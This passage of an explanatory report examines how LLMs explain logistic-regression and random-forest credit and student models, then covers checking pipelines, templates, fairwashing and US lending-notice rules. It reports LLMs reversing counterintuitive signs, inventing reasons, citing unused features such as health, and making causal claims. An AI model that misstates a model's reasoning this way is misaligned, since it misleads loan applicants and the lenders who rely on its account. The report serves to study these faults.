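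The researchers scored the texts against the original tables, so an LLM that copied every reversed sign would have scored zero. Based on the LLMs' error rate on normal tables, they expected scores of about 4%. The table below gives the lowest and highest actual scores from four runs.

| | Sign accuracy, normal tables | Signs that reverted to the original, reversed tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3–98.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
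| Llama 3 70B | 96.2% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3–98.8% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 98.3–99.6% | 15.0–17.5% |

The LLMs used the altered tables, since they reverted at most 6% of the ranks. They accepted the reversed order of importance but changed many of the directions back. This fits with expectations being the cause, because common sense is a much better guide to whether goals help a football team than to whether they matter more than fouls.

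In the student data, the sign that reverted most often was the one for the number of classes a student had previously failed. The reversed sign implied that past failures help a student pass, which is hard to explain. The changes also went in the intuitive direction, but the researchers caution that this was largely predetermined. The original signs were mostly sensible, so nearly any mistake about a reversed table would restore a sensible sign. The variation between features and the size of the overall effect are better evidence than the direction of the changes.

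The scoring may contain errors because the extractor was also an LLM and could have "corrected" an odd but accurate sentence while reading it. The checks on the extractor did not measure this. Reversing four signs at once also creates a much stranger model than most lenders would use, so the rate could be different for a model with a single counterintuitive weight.

### Reasons that the weights do not contain

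Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that asking the LLM for reasons, as their prompt did, contributes to the reversed signs. If the LLM can't find a good reason why lacking a checking account would lower someone's risk, writing that it raises the risk is easier.

Their data do not settle this. They also tried a shorter prompt with the same tables but only brief instructions, and sign accuracy on normal tables was 77% to 92%, compared with 96% to 99% for the longer prompt. But the longer prompt differed in several ways, including an instruction to make each feature's direction clear. A proper test would remove only the request for reasons and use tables with counterintuitive signs.

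A reason can be unfounded even when the sign is correct. For example, a letter might explain the −0.4 by suggesting that applicants without an account bank elsewhere. That may be true, but nobody could verify it from the formula.

Sometimes an analyst can find the reason for an odd sign by examining the model further. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) describes a model of horse races in which a poor past record increased a horse's score. The model also included an estimate of each horse's ability. The coefficient for a poor record was +0.65 with those estimates and −0.32, the expected sign, without them. Among horses of equal estimated ability, a poor record indicates that a horse has been performing below its level.

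Reversing the odd sign, along with one other counterintuitive sign, reduced the share of correctly predicted winners from 19.2% to 15.7%, so an LLM that "corrected" these signs in its explanation would be describing a worse model. The reason for the odd sign was found by fitting the model a second time, which an LLM with only the table of weights cannot do.

LLMs can also cite a factor that the model didn't use. Van den Bulck and colleagues told the LLMs that the student model had not used health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its texts for students in poor health, compared with 2% for the others, and nearly half of all its mentions were claims that health affected the outcome. When the researchers changed the health entry in healthy students' records to "bad", the share of texts mentioning health rose from 2% to 44%. For a logistic regression, this would be like explaining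 a loan refusal by a feature that isn't in the formula.

### Causal claims and advice

In their prompt, Van den Bulck and colleagues also asked what the person should do next. In one example, the forest had given a German applicant a 70% risk of being a bad borrower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained the refusal with no errors in value, sign or rank. It then advised the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48, borrow less and build up the balance in their checking account.

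None of the three scores covers this advice. The loan amount wasn't among the three features with SHAP values in the prompt, so the suggestion to borrow less rested only on a comparison with approved applicants. The advice about the 48-month term had more support, but a SHAP value does not show what the forest would predict for 18 months.

The raw weights of a logistic regression are enough to answer that question, which makes advice easier to check, but the advice can still be wrong. An LLM might write "raise your income and you will be approved". The target calculated earlier for the loan applicant, an income of about 59,900 dollars, assumes that every other feature stays the same. But the debt ratio is debt as a percentage of income, so it would fall below 20% as income rose unless the applicant also borrowed more. With the same 10,000 dollars of debt, an income of about 56,400 dollars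 would be enough. An LLM that changes only income in the formula would overstate the necessary raise by more than half.

The sentence also presents approval as certain, though it depends on whether the lender keeps the same model and limit. Telling applicants that a higher income would make them less likely to default treats a weight as a cause. Reversed signs pose a more practical danger, because an applicant who is told that the lack of a checking account counted against them may open one, which would raise the estimated risk of default.

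No study in this area has counted how often LLMs turn weights into causal claims. The closest evidence comes from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten LLMs on common mistakes in causal reasoning. Each LLM received simulated data and a question such as whether a drug helps patients recover. In some datasets, the drug appeared to help overall even though it harmed both younger and older patients. A grader awarded points for avoiding the mistake and for a sound analysis.

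The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 43% of the points when it could write code and 41% when it could not. Without code, it scored 61% on the easiest versions of the questions, which named the factor to adjust for, and 18% on the hardest, which gave no hints. It was evidently much better at adjusting for a factor it was told about than at recognizing on its own that it needed to adjust. Part of the drop may come from the grading, because the easier questions also listed what a full answer should include.

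In a smaller test with real figures on Dutch research grants, all the LLMs that Du and colleagues tested gave an explanation for the difference in success rates between men and women. Some blamed gender bias and others blamed how applications were spread across disciplines. A statistical check supported neither explanation. The LLMs are now old and were asked to analyse data, so these results are only indirect evidence about letters based on a fitted model. But as with the invented reasons above, the LLMs gave a cause that the numbers did not support.

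### Separating reading from guessing

If an LLM writes "your missed payment raised our estimate", the sentence is correct whether the LLM read the weight or just assumed that missed payments are bad. Testing it on sensible weights can't distinguish the two. An experiment has to make the weights disagree with expectations, or remove the expectations by replacing the feature names with neutral labels. For the checking account, it would look like this:

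| What the LLM sees | Correct direction | Direction from common sense |
|---|---|---|
| No checking account, −0.4 | lowered | raised |
| No checking account, +0.4 | raised | raised |
| Feature D, −0.4 | lowered | none |
| Feature D, +0.4 | raised | none |

An LLM that fails only in the top row is relying on its expectations. If it also fails on Feature D, it has trouble with signs in general. Even with neutral labels, an LLM could still misstate the facts to justify a refusal. Researchers could test for this by changing the decision while keeping the contributions the same. If the lender's limit were 15% instead of 10%, the lender would approve the same applicant with the same table, so any change in the stated directions would have to come from the decision.

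Negative wording could also contribute to the errors, because "having no account lowered your risk" takes some effort to follow. The lender could instead record whether the applicant has an account, with a weight of +0.4 and an intercept of −2.4, without changing any prediction. Fewer errors with this version would suggest that the wording was part of the problem.

No published study appears to have run this full set of comparisons on the raw weights of a logistic regression. The closest is Bordt and colleagues' test with altered additive models, which covered only two examples. Singh and colleagues tested printed equations with neutral names such as x₀, but had no matching set with real names, so their tests don't measure how much the names matter.

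In a similar control on a related task, Du and colleagues gave LLMs data showing that a drink was either beneficial or harmful, and changed only the brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when its name was "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so the name had no effect on its answer, but it was wrong both times the data showed harm.

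Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, changed the model instead of the labels. They removed the most important feature from each of three tree-based classifiers and retrained them. For example, they removed the number of prior crimes from a model of reoffending. An LLM with no access to either version wrote explanations, and a second LLM used them to predict whether changing a feature would raise or lower the model's output, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

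Explanations of the original models scored 0.74, even though the LLM that wrote them had no access to the models' behaviour. After the change, the average was 0.68 in the paper's text but 0.60 in its results table, and the score for reoffending fell from 0.78 to 0.54. An LLM can therefore score well on familiar data by using general knowledge, as long as the model being explained matches that knowledge. But each dataset had only 12 questions, and retraining also changed the models in other ways.

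Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small neural networks as plain text, with no tools and no class names. One network had learned to sort pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. Ahmed moved the vehicles to different output positions, which did not change the network's accuracy.

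Claude correctly worked out from the signs in the final layer which four outputs belonged together. It then named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. The final layer of such a network is linear, so a recent LLM read the signs of linear weights correctly and got their meaning from memory. But this was a single run, and Claude had to supply the class names itself because the prompt did not include them. Writing a loan letter is easier in that respect because the prompt names every feature.

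Experiments on loan models would also benefit from measuring which signs an LLM expects before it sees the weights. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to ask an LLM in several wordings whether a feature is positively or negatively associated with the outcome, and compare the scores it assigns to the two answers. The average across wordings gives the expected sign, and the spread shows how firm the expectation is. Researchers could then check whether sign errors become more common as expectations get firmer, instead of deciding for themselves which weights are counterintuitive.

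### Whether newer models make fewer errors

The best models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study made far fewer sign errors than the small ones, but the difference had little to do with release date. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) did better than the December 2025 version of Mistral Large, and Ministral 14B (December 2025) was only five points ahead of GPT-4o mini (July 2024). Accuracy was more closely related to price, which matters to lenders that run a small model on their own computers to keep applicants' data private.

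Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score of 98.6% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a high average can hide a serious weakness. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' normal tables, but roughly a quarter of the signs reverted when it described the reversed tables. The datasets differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Sonnet 4.6's results on the German values that sound bad are more informative and suggest real but incomplete progress. Repeating the reversed-table experiment with current models would give a clearer answer.

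Results on a related task vary widely between models. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four LLMs on published findings about the effects of policies. Some findings were counterintuitive, such as one that fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more parents late. The LLMs had to say whether each effect was an increase, a decrease or neither. On the counterintuitive findings, accuracy was 94.5% for GPT-5.2, 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.2% for GPT-4.1. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Sonnet 4.5 even though it is newer and larger.

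The LLMs were about as accurate on counterintuitive findings (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Prompting them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 27 points on the obvious findings but by only 14 on the counterintuitive ones. The benchmark is weak evidence about letters, because the LLMs had to recall or work out the findings, whereas a letter writer has the correct sign in the prompt. The results are still a reason to test whether step-by-step reasoning helps less with a weight like −0.4 than with an ordinary one.

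## Checking and correcting an explanation before it is used

In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one in 70 directions wrong. Most of the sign errors in the study presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. A lender that still wants an LLM to write its letters can prepare the input better, restrict what the LLM may write, and check each letter before sending it.

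### Preparing the input

An LLM that gets only the raw weights of the loan model has to subtract averages, multiply and sort before it can write a word. A program can do all of that first and give the LLM a table like this:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Centred contribution | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.3 | +0.56 | raised it |
| Income | 50,000 dollars | 70,000 dollars | +0.40 | raised it |
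| No checking account | yes | 40% of applicants | −0.24 | lowered it |
| Debt ratio | 20% | 15% | +0.15 | raised it |

With the last column, the LLM doesn't have to work out whether a plus sign is good or bad. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) passes directions to an LLM in a similar way, but its evaluation covered only how well the feature attributions matched the neural networks, not how well the LLM's text matched the attributions.

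*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) checked LLM-written explanations of random forests that predict diabetes and strokes. Each case had a fixed "explanation card" containing the patient's data, the SHAP values and their directions, and restrictions on causal claims and treatment advice. Two recent open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each wrote a text from every card in one attempt, with no review. As measured by an LLM extractor, they gave 99.5% and 100% of the directions correctly. The study did not test a card without the directions, so this accuracy may be largely due to the models rather than the card. Labelling the directions in words does not guarantee a correct explanation, since phi-2 was given such labels and still reversed signs.

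The lender also has to choose which group's averages to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares declined applicants with those who passed, and notes that the leading reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group. Suppose the lender's approved applicants on average earn 90,000 dollars and have missed 0.2 payments. Measured from those averages, income contributes +0.80 and the missed payment +0.64, so income becomes the main reason. Either comparison is defensible, but the averages in the prompt should come from the group used to calculate the contributions. Otherwise an applicant who earns 80,000 dollars could read that their income was below average and also that it counted in their favour.

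Limiting an explanation to fewer features mainly helps an LLM rank them correctly. When He and Martens had an LLM describe eight features instead of four, rank accuracy in the first drafts fell from about 90% to 75%, while sign accuracy stayed at about 96%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because one misplaced feature can shift the ranks of up to seven others.

### Worked examples and templates

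A lender can control the style of explanations with worked examples. Explingo shows its LLM a few human-written explanations, and Cedro and Martens found that GPT-4.1 largely copied the examples' form, a single long sentence. In Musicco and colleagues' version of Explingo, the texts averaged 38 words, compared with 167 and 215 for plain prompts. The shorter texts were no more accurate. Their directions were 99.9% correct, about the same as with the plain prompts, but their rank agreement was 87%, compared with nearly 100%.

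A template gives more control over the content. In "Your ___ of ___ ___ our estimate of your risk", a program fills in the feature, the value and the verb, choosing "raised" or "lowered" based on the sign. The LLM may join the sentences and smooth the transitions, but if it can also change the verb, it can still reverse the sign. It is safer to have the LLM write around a blank and the program insert the verb afterwards.

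The wording of the template can also mislead readers. In an example from Cedro and Martens, the model predicted that a 22-year-old who wanted to borrow 3,632 euros was a good credit risk. The loan amount counted against the applicant (+0.13, where plus means towards bad risk), and age counted in their favour (−0.12). But the template follows the prediction of good credit risk with the statement that the amount "has a positive influence on the prediction", which most readers would take to mean that the amount helped.

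The freer texts that GPT-4.1 wrote about the same applicant contain errors. In one, the applicant's youth "contributed to a higher risk classification". In another, the loan amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability" and is given as the main reason for the good rating. One applicant is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the template was at least consistent about the direction of each feature's effect.

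Rewriting can also lose information without adding errors. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied LLMs that answer questions about a passage. They described the most influential part of the passage using either a fixed template or a smoother sentence written by GPT-4o mini, then had another LLM use the description to predict the first LLM's answers to new questions. The template that quoted a whole sentence raised the share of predictions that matched exactly by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the rewritten version raised it by only about 2. The amount of text probably matters more here than the style, because templates that quoted single words hardly helped either.

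### What a check on the loan letter catches

An extractor reads the letter that gives the missing checking account as a reason for refusal and records the direction stated for each feature: missed payment raised, debt ratio raised, no checking account raised, income lowered. A program then codes "raised" as +1 and "lowered" as −1 and multiplies each code by the feature's contribution. A negative product means the stated direction is wrong. For the missing account, the product is (+1) × (−0.4) = −0.4, so the program rejects the letter and reports that the direction should be "lowered".

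The program has to use the same baseline as the letter, or it could reject the correct claim about income.

The comparison always gives the same result, but the extraction may not. Musicco and colleagues tried replacing the LLM extractor with a program that looks for phrases such as "raises" and "negative contribution" near each feature's name. On the Explingo texts, the program measured sign agreement at 7.5%, compared with 99.9% for the LLM extractor. Keyword matching is therefore only suitable for letters with fixed wording.

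Some faulty letters pass even with perfect extraction:

| Sentence in the letter | Result of the sign check | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Your lack of a checking account raised our estimate." | fails | wrong direction |
| "Your lack of a checking account lowered our estimate, as you probably bank elsewhere." | passes | invented reason |
| "Your missed payment has made you more likely to default." | passes | causal claim |
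| "Your debt ratio raised our estimate." (no other reason given) | passes | omits the missed payment, which mattered more |

The omission is the easiest to fix, because a program can check each letter against a list of features it must mention. The lender could also reject any letter in which the extractor finds an invented reason. The extractor built by He and Martens already records such reasons, but their system doesn't act on them. Causal claims are harder to catch with a list of forbidden words. Banning "because" would also block the true statement "We declined your application because our estimate was above 10%".

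An explanation's layout can also mislead. In one of Musicco and colleagues' stroke cases, the explanation listed every feature under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, although two of the features had lowered the prediction. An LLM reviewer flagged this and sent the explanation back for revision.

### Revising the text after feedback

He and Martens automated the whole cycle of checking and rewriting. One LLM plays up to four roles:

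- The narrator writes the text and revises it after feedback, with the SHAP table in its prompt.
- The evaluator extracts the text's claims for comparison with the table. Its feedback names the feature and the type of error but not the correct answer.
- The critic adds the correct answer and tells the narrator what to change. In one version an LLM condenses these instructions, and in another they come directly from fixed rules.
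- The coherence agent reads the text without the table and suggests changes to make it flow better.

They tested five combinations of these roles on 100 texts, 20 each about school exams, football awards, German loans, diabetes and strokes. The predictions came from random forests, and each text described four features. An older DeepSeek model wrote all the first drafts, so every system started from the same texts. The table shows how many of the 100 texts contained an error, according to the evaluator. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it covers the drafts and the texts after one and two revisions, and for the other LLMs, only the texts after two.

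| Roles besides the narrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Medium 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 → 6 → 3 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 21 |
| Evaluator, LLM critic | 30 → 13 → 9 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic | 30 → 10 → 8 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Evaluator, LLM critic, coherence agent | 30 → 20 → 28 | 25 | 21 | 28 | 47 |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic, coherence agent | 30 → 22 → 25 | 24 | 24 | 35 | 41 |

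Claude did best with the simplest system. Two revisions raised its rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100% and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%. The other systems cost little more, at roughly two euro cents per text for Claude on average. However, the critic made Claude's results slightly worse. Its feedback sometimes limited Claude to reordering sentences, so vague words such as "slightly" stayed in the text and the evaluator kept misinterpreting them. Without that restriction, Claude replaced them with phrases such as "the second most impactful factor".

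DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral needed the critic. DeepSeek had 14 faulty texts without it, and 10 of these remained faulty because the feedback was too vague. With the critic, only one text remained faulty for that reason.

He and Martens sorted the errors by cause:

- Unclear feedback. For example, Claude learned that the value for savings was wrong but not what it should be, and never fixed it.
- Extraction mistakes, where the evaluator flagged a text that was arguably correct.
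- Counterintuitive features. In one draft, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text presented it as a disadvantage.
- Misleading advice from the coherence agent.
- Writing errors with no identifiable cause, a category they used only for the first drafts.

Revision fixed most of the errors about counterintuitive features, though one student text by DeepSeek kept its error even with a critic that could supply the correct sign. Extraction mistakes were more persistent. After up to nine revisions with the rule-based critic, 27 texts from the five LLMs were still faulty, 23 of them because of extraction mistakes.

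A majority vote among five extractors helped most of the systems. It cut Mistral's faulty texts from 21 to 7 in the simplest system and Claude's from 3 to 1. But it raised DeepSeek's from 5 to 9 with the LLM critic, because DeepSeek was better at extraction than the LLMs that outvoted it.

The main weakness of these results is that the evaluator both guides the revisions and scores the final text. If it misses an error, the narrator gets no feedback about it and the text counts as correct. He and Martens did not look for missed errors. They rely on Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' test with shuffled tables, which is weak evidence about whether the evaluator catches a single reversed sign. An extractor that plays no part in the revisions would give a more trustworthy final score.

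The result also depends on the quality of the first draft. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its own drafts, the rule-based critic brought its overall accuracy to 99.9%, and the one remaining error was an extraction mistake.

### When better flow makes the text less accurate

Some of the coherence agent's advice was useful, such as its comment that the "most influential" factor in one text could not have raised a student's chances only "slightly". In a loan text, however, it suggested moving a sentence about other instalment plans to the end so that all the favourable factors came together. This would have made the paragraph read better but put the features in the wrong order of importance. The agent also sometimes suggested reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense.

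The revisions mostly harmed the order of the factors. With Claude and the LLM critic, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, while sign accuracy still rose from 95.8% to 98.0%. A letter can avoid this problem by grouping the factors and stating their ranks explicitly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the coherence agent because the systems that included it kept revising texts that were already correct, which gave them more chances to introduce errors.

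Cedro and Martens defend readable stories. They argue that an explanation should have a beginning, middle and end, connect causes with effects, read fluently and vary its vocabulary. They propose seven automatic measures of these qualities. One shuffles the sentences to see how much the text's perplexity rises:

$$\text{continuous structure rate} = \frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{perplexity}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

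In one example, shuffling the sentences of a story raises perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, an increase of 52%. Shuffling a plain list raises it from 4.65 to 6.49, an increase of 40%, so sentence order matters more in the story.

Other measures give higher scores to features that make a loan letter riskier. One counts phrases such as "due to" and "as a result", which can lead to causal claims that the weights can't support. Others favor varied vocabulary, but a letter that always uses "raised" and "lowered" is easier to check than one that switches between "weighed on", "tempered" and "nudged". None of the seven measures compares the text with the SHAP values. The text that turned the loan amount into a reason for the good rating came from XAIstories, one of the two methods that ranked highest on average.

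The measured advantage of stories is also smaller than the overall ranking suggests. Several measures require more than one sentence, so methods that write a single sentence automatically ranked last on them. When Cedro and Martens split their template into separate sentences, XAIstories scored significantly better than the template on only one of the seven measures. However, a comparison across six datasets can detect only large differences. On the German credit data, the template scored better on four of the seven. No readers took part, so the scores don't show whether people understand the stories better.

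Musicco and colleagues' results for patients show a similar conflict. Their full system has one LLM plan the text, another write it and a third review it. Three LLM judges ranked its patient texts above those of every other system, but its sign agreement was only 69.8%, compared with 99.2% for the runner-up, a single prompt that described the audience. Some of that gap may come from texts that didn't say whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. By design, the system also moved factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, towards the top. That may be helpful, but the order no longer shows which factors most influenced the model's prediction.

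### Leaving the LLM out

A lender could avoid all these problems by sending the table itself or a fixed template. Both give the same result every time, with no invented reasons. For a logistic regression, the contributions are exact, so the only errors left would be in the lender's data or code.

Van den Bulck and colleagues reply that loan applicants can't be expected to know what a SHAP value such as +0.135 means or how to compare it with others. They also cite studies in which lay readers preferred written explanations to raw numbers. These are strong reasons not to send the table, but much weaker reasons not to use a template, which is also written in words. The best argument against templates is that people may not like them. In Feustel and colleagues' study, laypeople preferred the LLM's answers overall, even though experts found the template more accurate on SHAP values.

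Good template sentences for the loan model would not take long to write. The model has four features with two directions each, so it needs eight sentences, and a model with 24 features would need 48. An LLM could draft them, and a person who knows the model could check every one before the lender sends the first letter. The lender would then need an LLM only for applicants' follow-up questions, which no fixed set of sentences can cover, and those answers would still need checking one by one.

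## What short explanations leave out, and what lending law requires

A lender can mislead applicants by choosing which sentences to send, even if its staff have checked every template sentence. A letter that lists the top three factors leaves out the rest of the model, which may include something the lender would rather not mention. US credit decisions are a good place to study this problem because scorecards are often logistic regressions and the law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

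### Three true reasons and a missing fourth

Suppose the lender adds the applicant's sex to its model. Being a woman adds 0.25 to the log-odds, the intercept becomes −2.25 and the other weights stay the same. The applicant from the earlier examples is a woman, so her log-odds are still −2.0, her risk is still 11.9% and the lender refuses her as before. Half of all applicants are women. Relative to the average applicant, four factors raised her estimate: the missed payment (+0.56), her income (+0.40), her debt ratio (+0.15) and her sex (+0.125).

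A letter limited to three reasons would give the missed payment, the income and the debt ratio. Every sentence in it would be true, but it would omit her sex, even though a man with the same finances would have had a risk of 9.5% and got the loan. It would include the debt ratio, even though with an average ratio her risk would have been 10.4% and the lender would still have refused her.

The choice of baseline helps hide the omitted factor, her sex. Contributions are measured from the average applicant, whose value for sex is halfway between a man's and a woman's, so her sex contributes only half of the 0.25. If they were measured from zero instead, her income would have lowered the estimate and her sex would have been the third reason.

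The accuracy scores described earlier would not detect this, and neither would a completeness score that covers only the top three features. The LLM may not be the cause, since it cannot mention a fourth feature if its prompt contains only three.

Proxies are harder to spot. The lender could drop sex from the model and instead use gaps in employment, which might be much more common among women. An accurate letter could then name the gap as a reason without the applicant learning whom that feature mostly affects. A full table of weights would reveal a weight on sex, but showing that employment gaps stand in for sex takes data on which applicants have gaps. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending.

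Fairwashing means choosing an explanation that makes a biased model look fair. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, in *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization*. Their program, LaundryML, started from an unfair model whose workings were hidden. It searched many short lists of if-then rules for ones that reproduced most of the model's decisions but scored better on a chosen measure of fairness. It found such lists for models trained on real data, so a company could present one as the explanation of its unfair model.

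That trick is harder to use with a logistic regression, because anyone with the weights can see that the rule list is a different model. But a three-reason letter can be selective without a substitute model, since it only needs a cut-off. LLMs make selection even easier, because a lender could generate twenty accurate letters and send the one that sounds most innocent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites earlier research on this risk in legal settings, where ambiguity can let a provider pick an explanation that is difficult to contest.

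### What a refusal notice has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, marital status and several other characteristics, according to the regulator's circular on Justia (2024). It also requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the specific, principal reasons or that they have a right to ask for them. Lenders do this in an adverse action notice, which they normally must send within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

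The detailed rules are in Regulation B. It is not enough to cite internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score, according to the text of the regulation quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff. "We estimate your risk at 12%, and our limit is 10%" would therefore not be sufficient on its own. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible, publishes an official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, with these further rules:

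- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a credit scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors scored in that system.
- In such a system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful".
- The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".

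Several of the LLM errors described earlier would break these rules. A letter that gives the missing checking account as a reason for refusal would be inaccurate because, although the lender scored that feature, it counted in the applicant's favour. Citing a feature that isn't in the formula, as GPT-4o mini did with students' health, would break the rule that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. An LLM that sees the application but not the weights can't be relied on to write a notice, because such LLMs often chose the wrong top four factors.

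Under the last rule in the list, a lawful notice can be very short. It can leave out the direction of each effect and any theory about why the feature matters. The commentary requires lenders to disclose a real reason such as "age of automobile" even if applicants can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The law doesn't require a theory, and an LLM that adds its own may get it wrong. Applicants may still want to know more than the minimum.

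The weights also don't always contain the reasons for a refusal. If an applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Lenders that use a credit bureau's score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered that score (five if the number of inquiries is one of them), but under the CFPB commentary, these don't replace the lender's own reasons. An LLM with both lists in its prompt could easily mix them up.

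The rules would force the lender to disclose the weight on sex only if it counts as a principal reason, a term the commentary doesn't define. The lender could argue that a factor in fourth place isn't principal, and the applicant could reply that without it she would have got the loan. Using sex this way would be illegal whatever the notice contained. But according to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress intended the notices partly as a deterrent, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The notices are a weak deterrent if they can omit a small but decisive factor.

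### The rules in late 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must give refused applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders that they could not simply tick a reason on its sample form if that reason didn't specifically and accurately describe why they had refused the applicant. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

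The withdrawal removed the regulator's explanation of how the duty applies to algorithms, but the duty remains. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the statute and the official commentary still stand.

A larger change makes unintended proxies much harder to challenge under Regulation B. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the regulation's "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule, such as a penalty for employment gaps, falls more heavily on a protected group. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date of the CFPB's rule. The new rule kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, so the weight on sex remains illegal.

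This may not be final, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models when it issued new guidance on model risk (OCC, 2026). It has since published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that this framework does not address loan refusals without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

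Colorado is going further than the federal rules. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks there must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A list of all the data would show that the lender had used the applicant's sex, even if a list of three reasons did not, but it would not necessarily show how much each item counted.

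### From scorecard points to reasons

A conventional scorecard divides each feature into categories and gives each category a weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the share of defaulters who fall in the category divided by the share of other borrowers who do. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of other borrowers have missed two or more payments, that category's weight of evidence is ln 3, or about 1.10. A logistic regression then multiplies these values by its fitted weights. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a category's value doesn't depend on the rest of the borrower's file, so using 85% of a credit limit gets the same value in a long, clean history as in a short one with recent late payments.

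Lenders usually turn the result into points, with more points for lower risk. Let k be the number of points per unit of log-odds. The points for feature j are then −kβⱼxⱼ, plus a constant, and the applicant's shortfall against the average of a comparison group is

$$\text{average points}_j - \text{applicant's points}_j = k\,\beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

which is just the centred contribution multiplied by k. On a scale where 20 points halve the odds of default, k is about 28.9, and the applicant's missed payment puts her 16 points below the average for all applicants.

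The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below a comparison group, which is either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The following table applies both methods to the original loan model, without the weight on sex. The averages for applicants who only just passed are invented, like the others, but they fit the model, giving log-odds of −2.34, or a risk of 8.8%.

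| Feature | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.3 | +0.56 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Income | 50,000 dollars | 70,000 dollars | +0.40 | 66,000 dollars | +0.32 |
| Debt ratio | 20% | 15% | +0.15 | 16% | +0.12 |
| No checking account | yes | 40% | −0.24 | 35% | −0.26 |
| Total | | | +0.87 | | +0.34 |

The missed payment is the leading reason for the denial when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income is the leading reason when the comparison is with those who just passed, many of whom had also missed a payment. A notice listing three reasons would include the same three either way. A lender whose letter opens with "the main reason for our decision" would have to choose one comparison.

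Comparing a refused applicant with people who just passed has another advantage. The applicant's log-odds are always higher than that group's average, so the contributions add up to more than zero and at least one must count against the applicant. When the limit is strict, this is not guaranteed for a comparison with all applicants.

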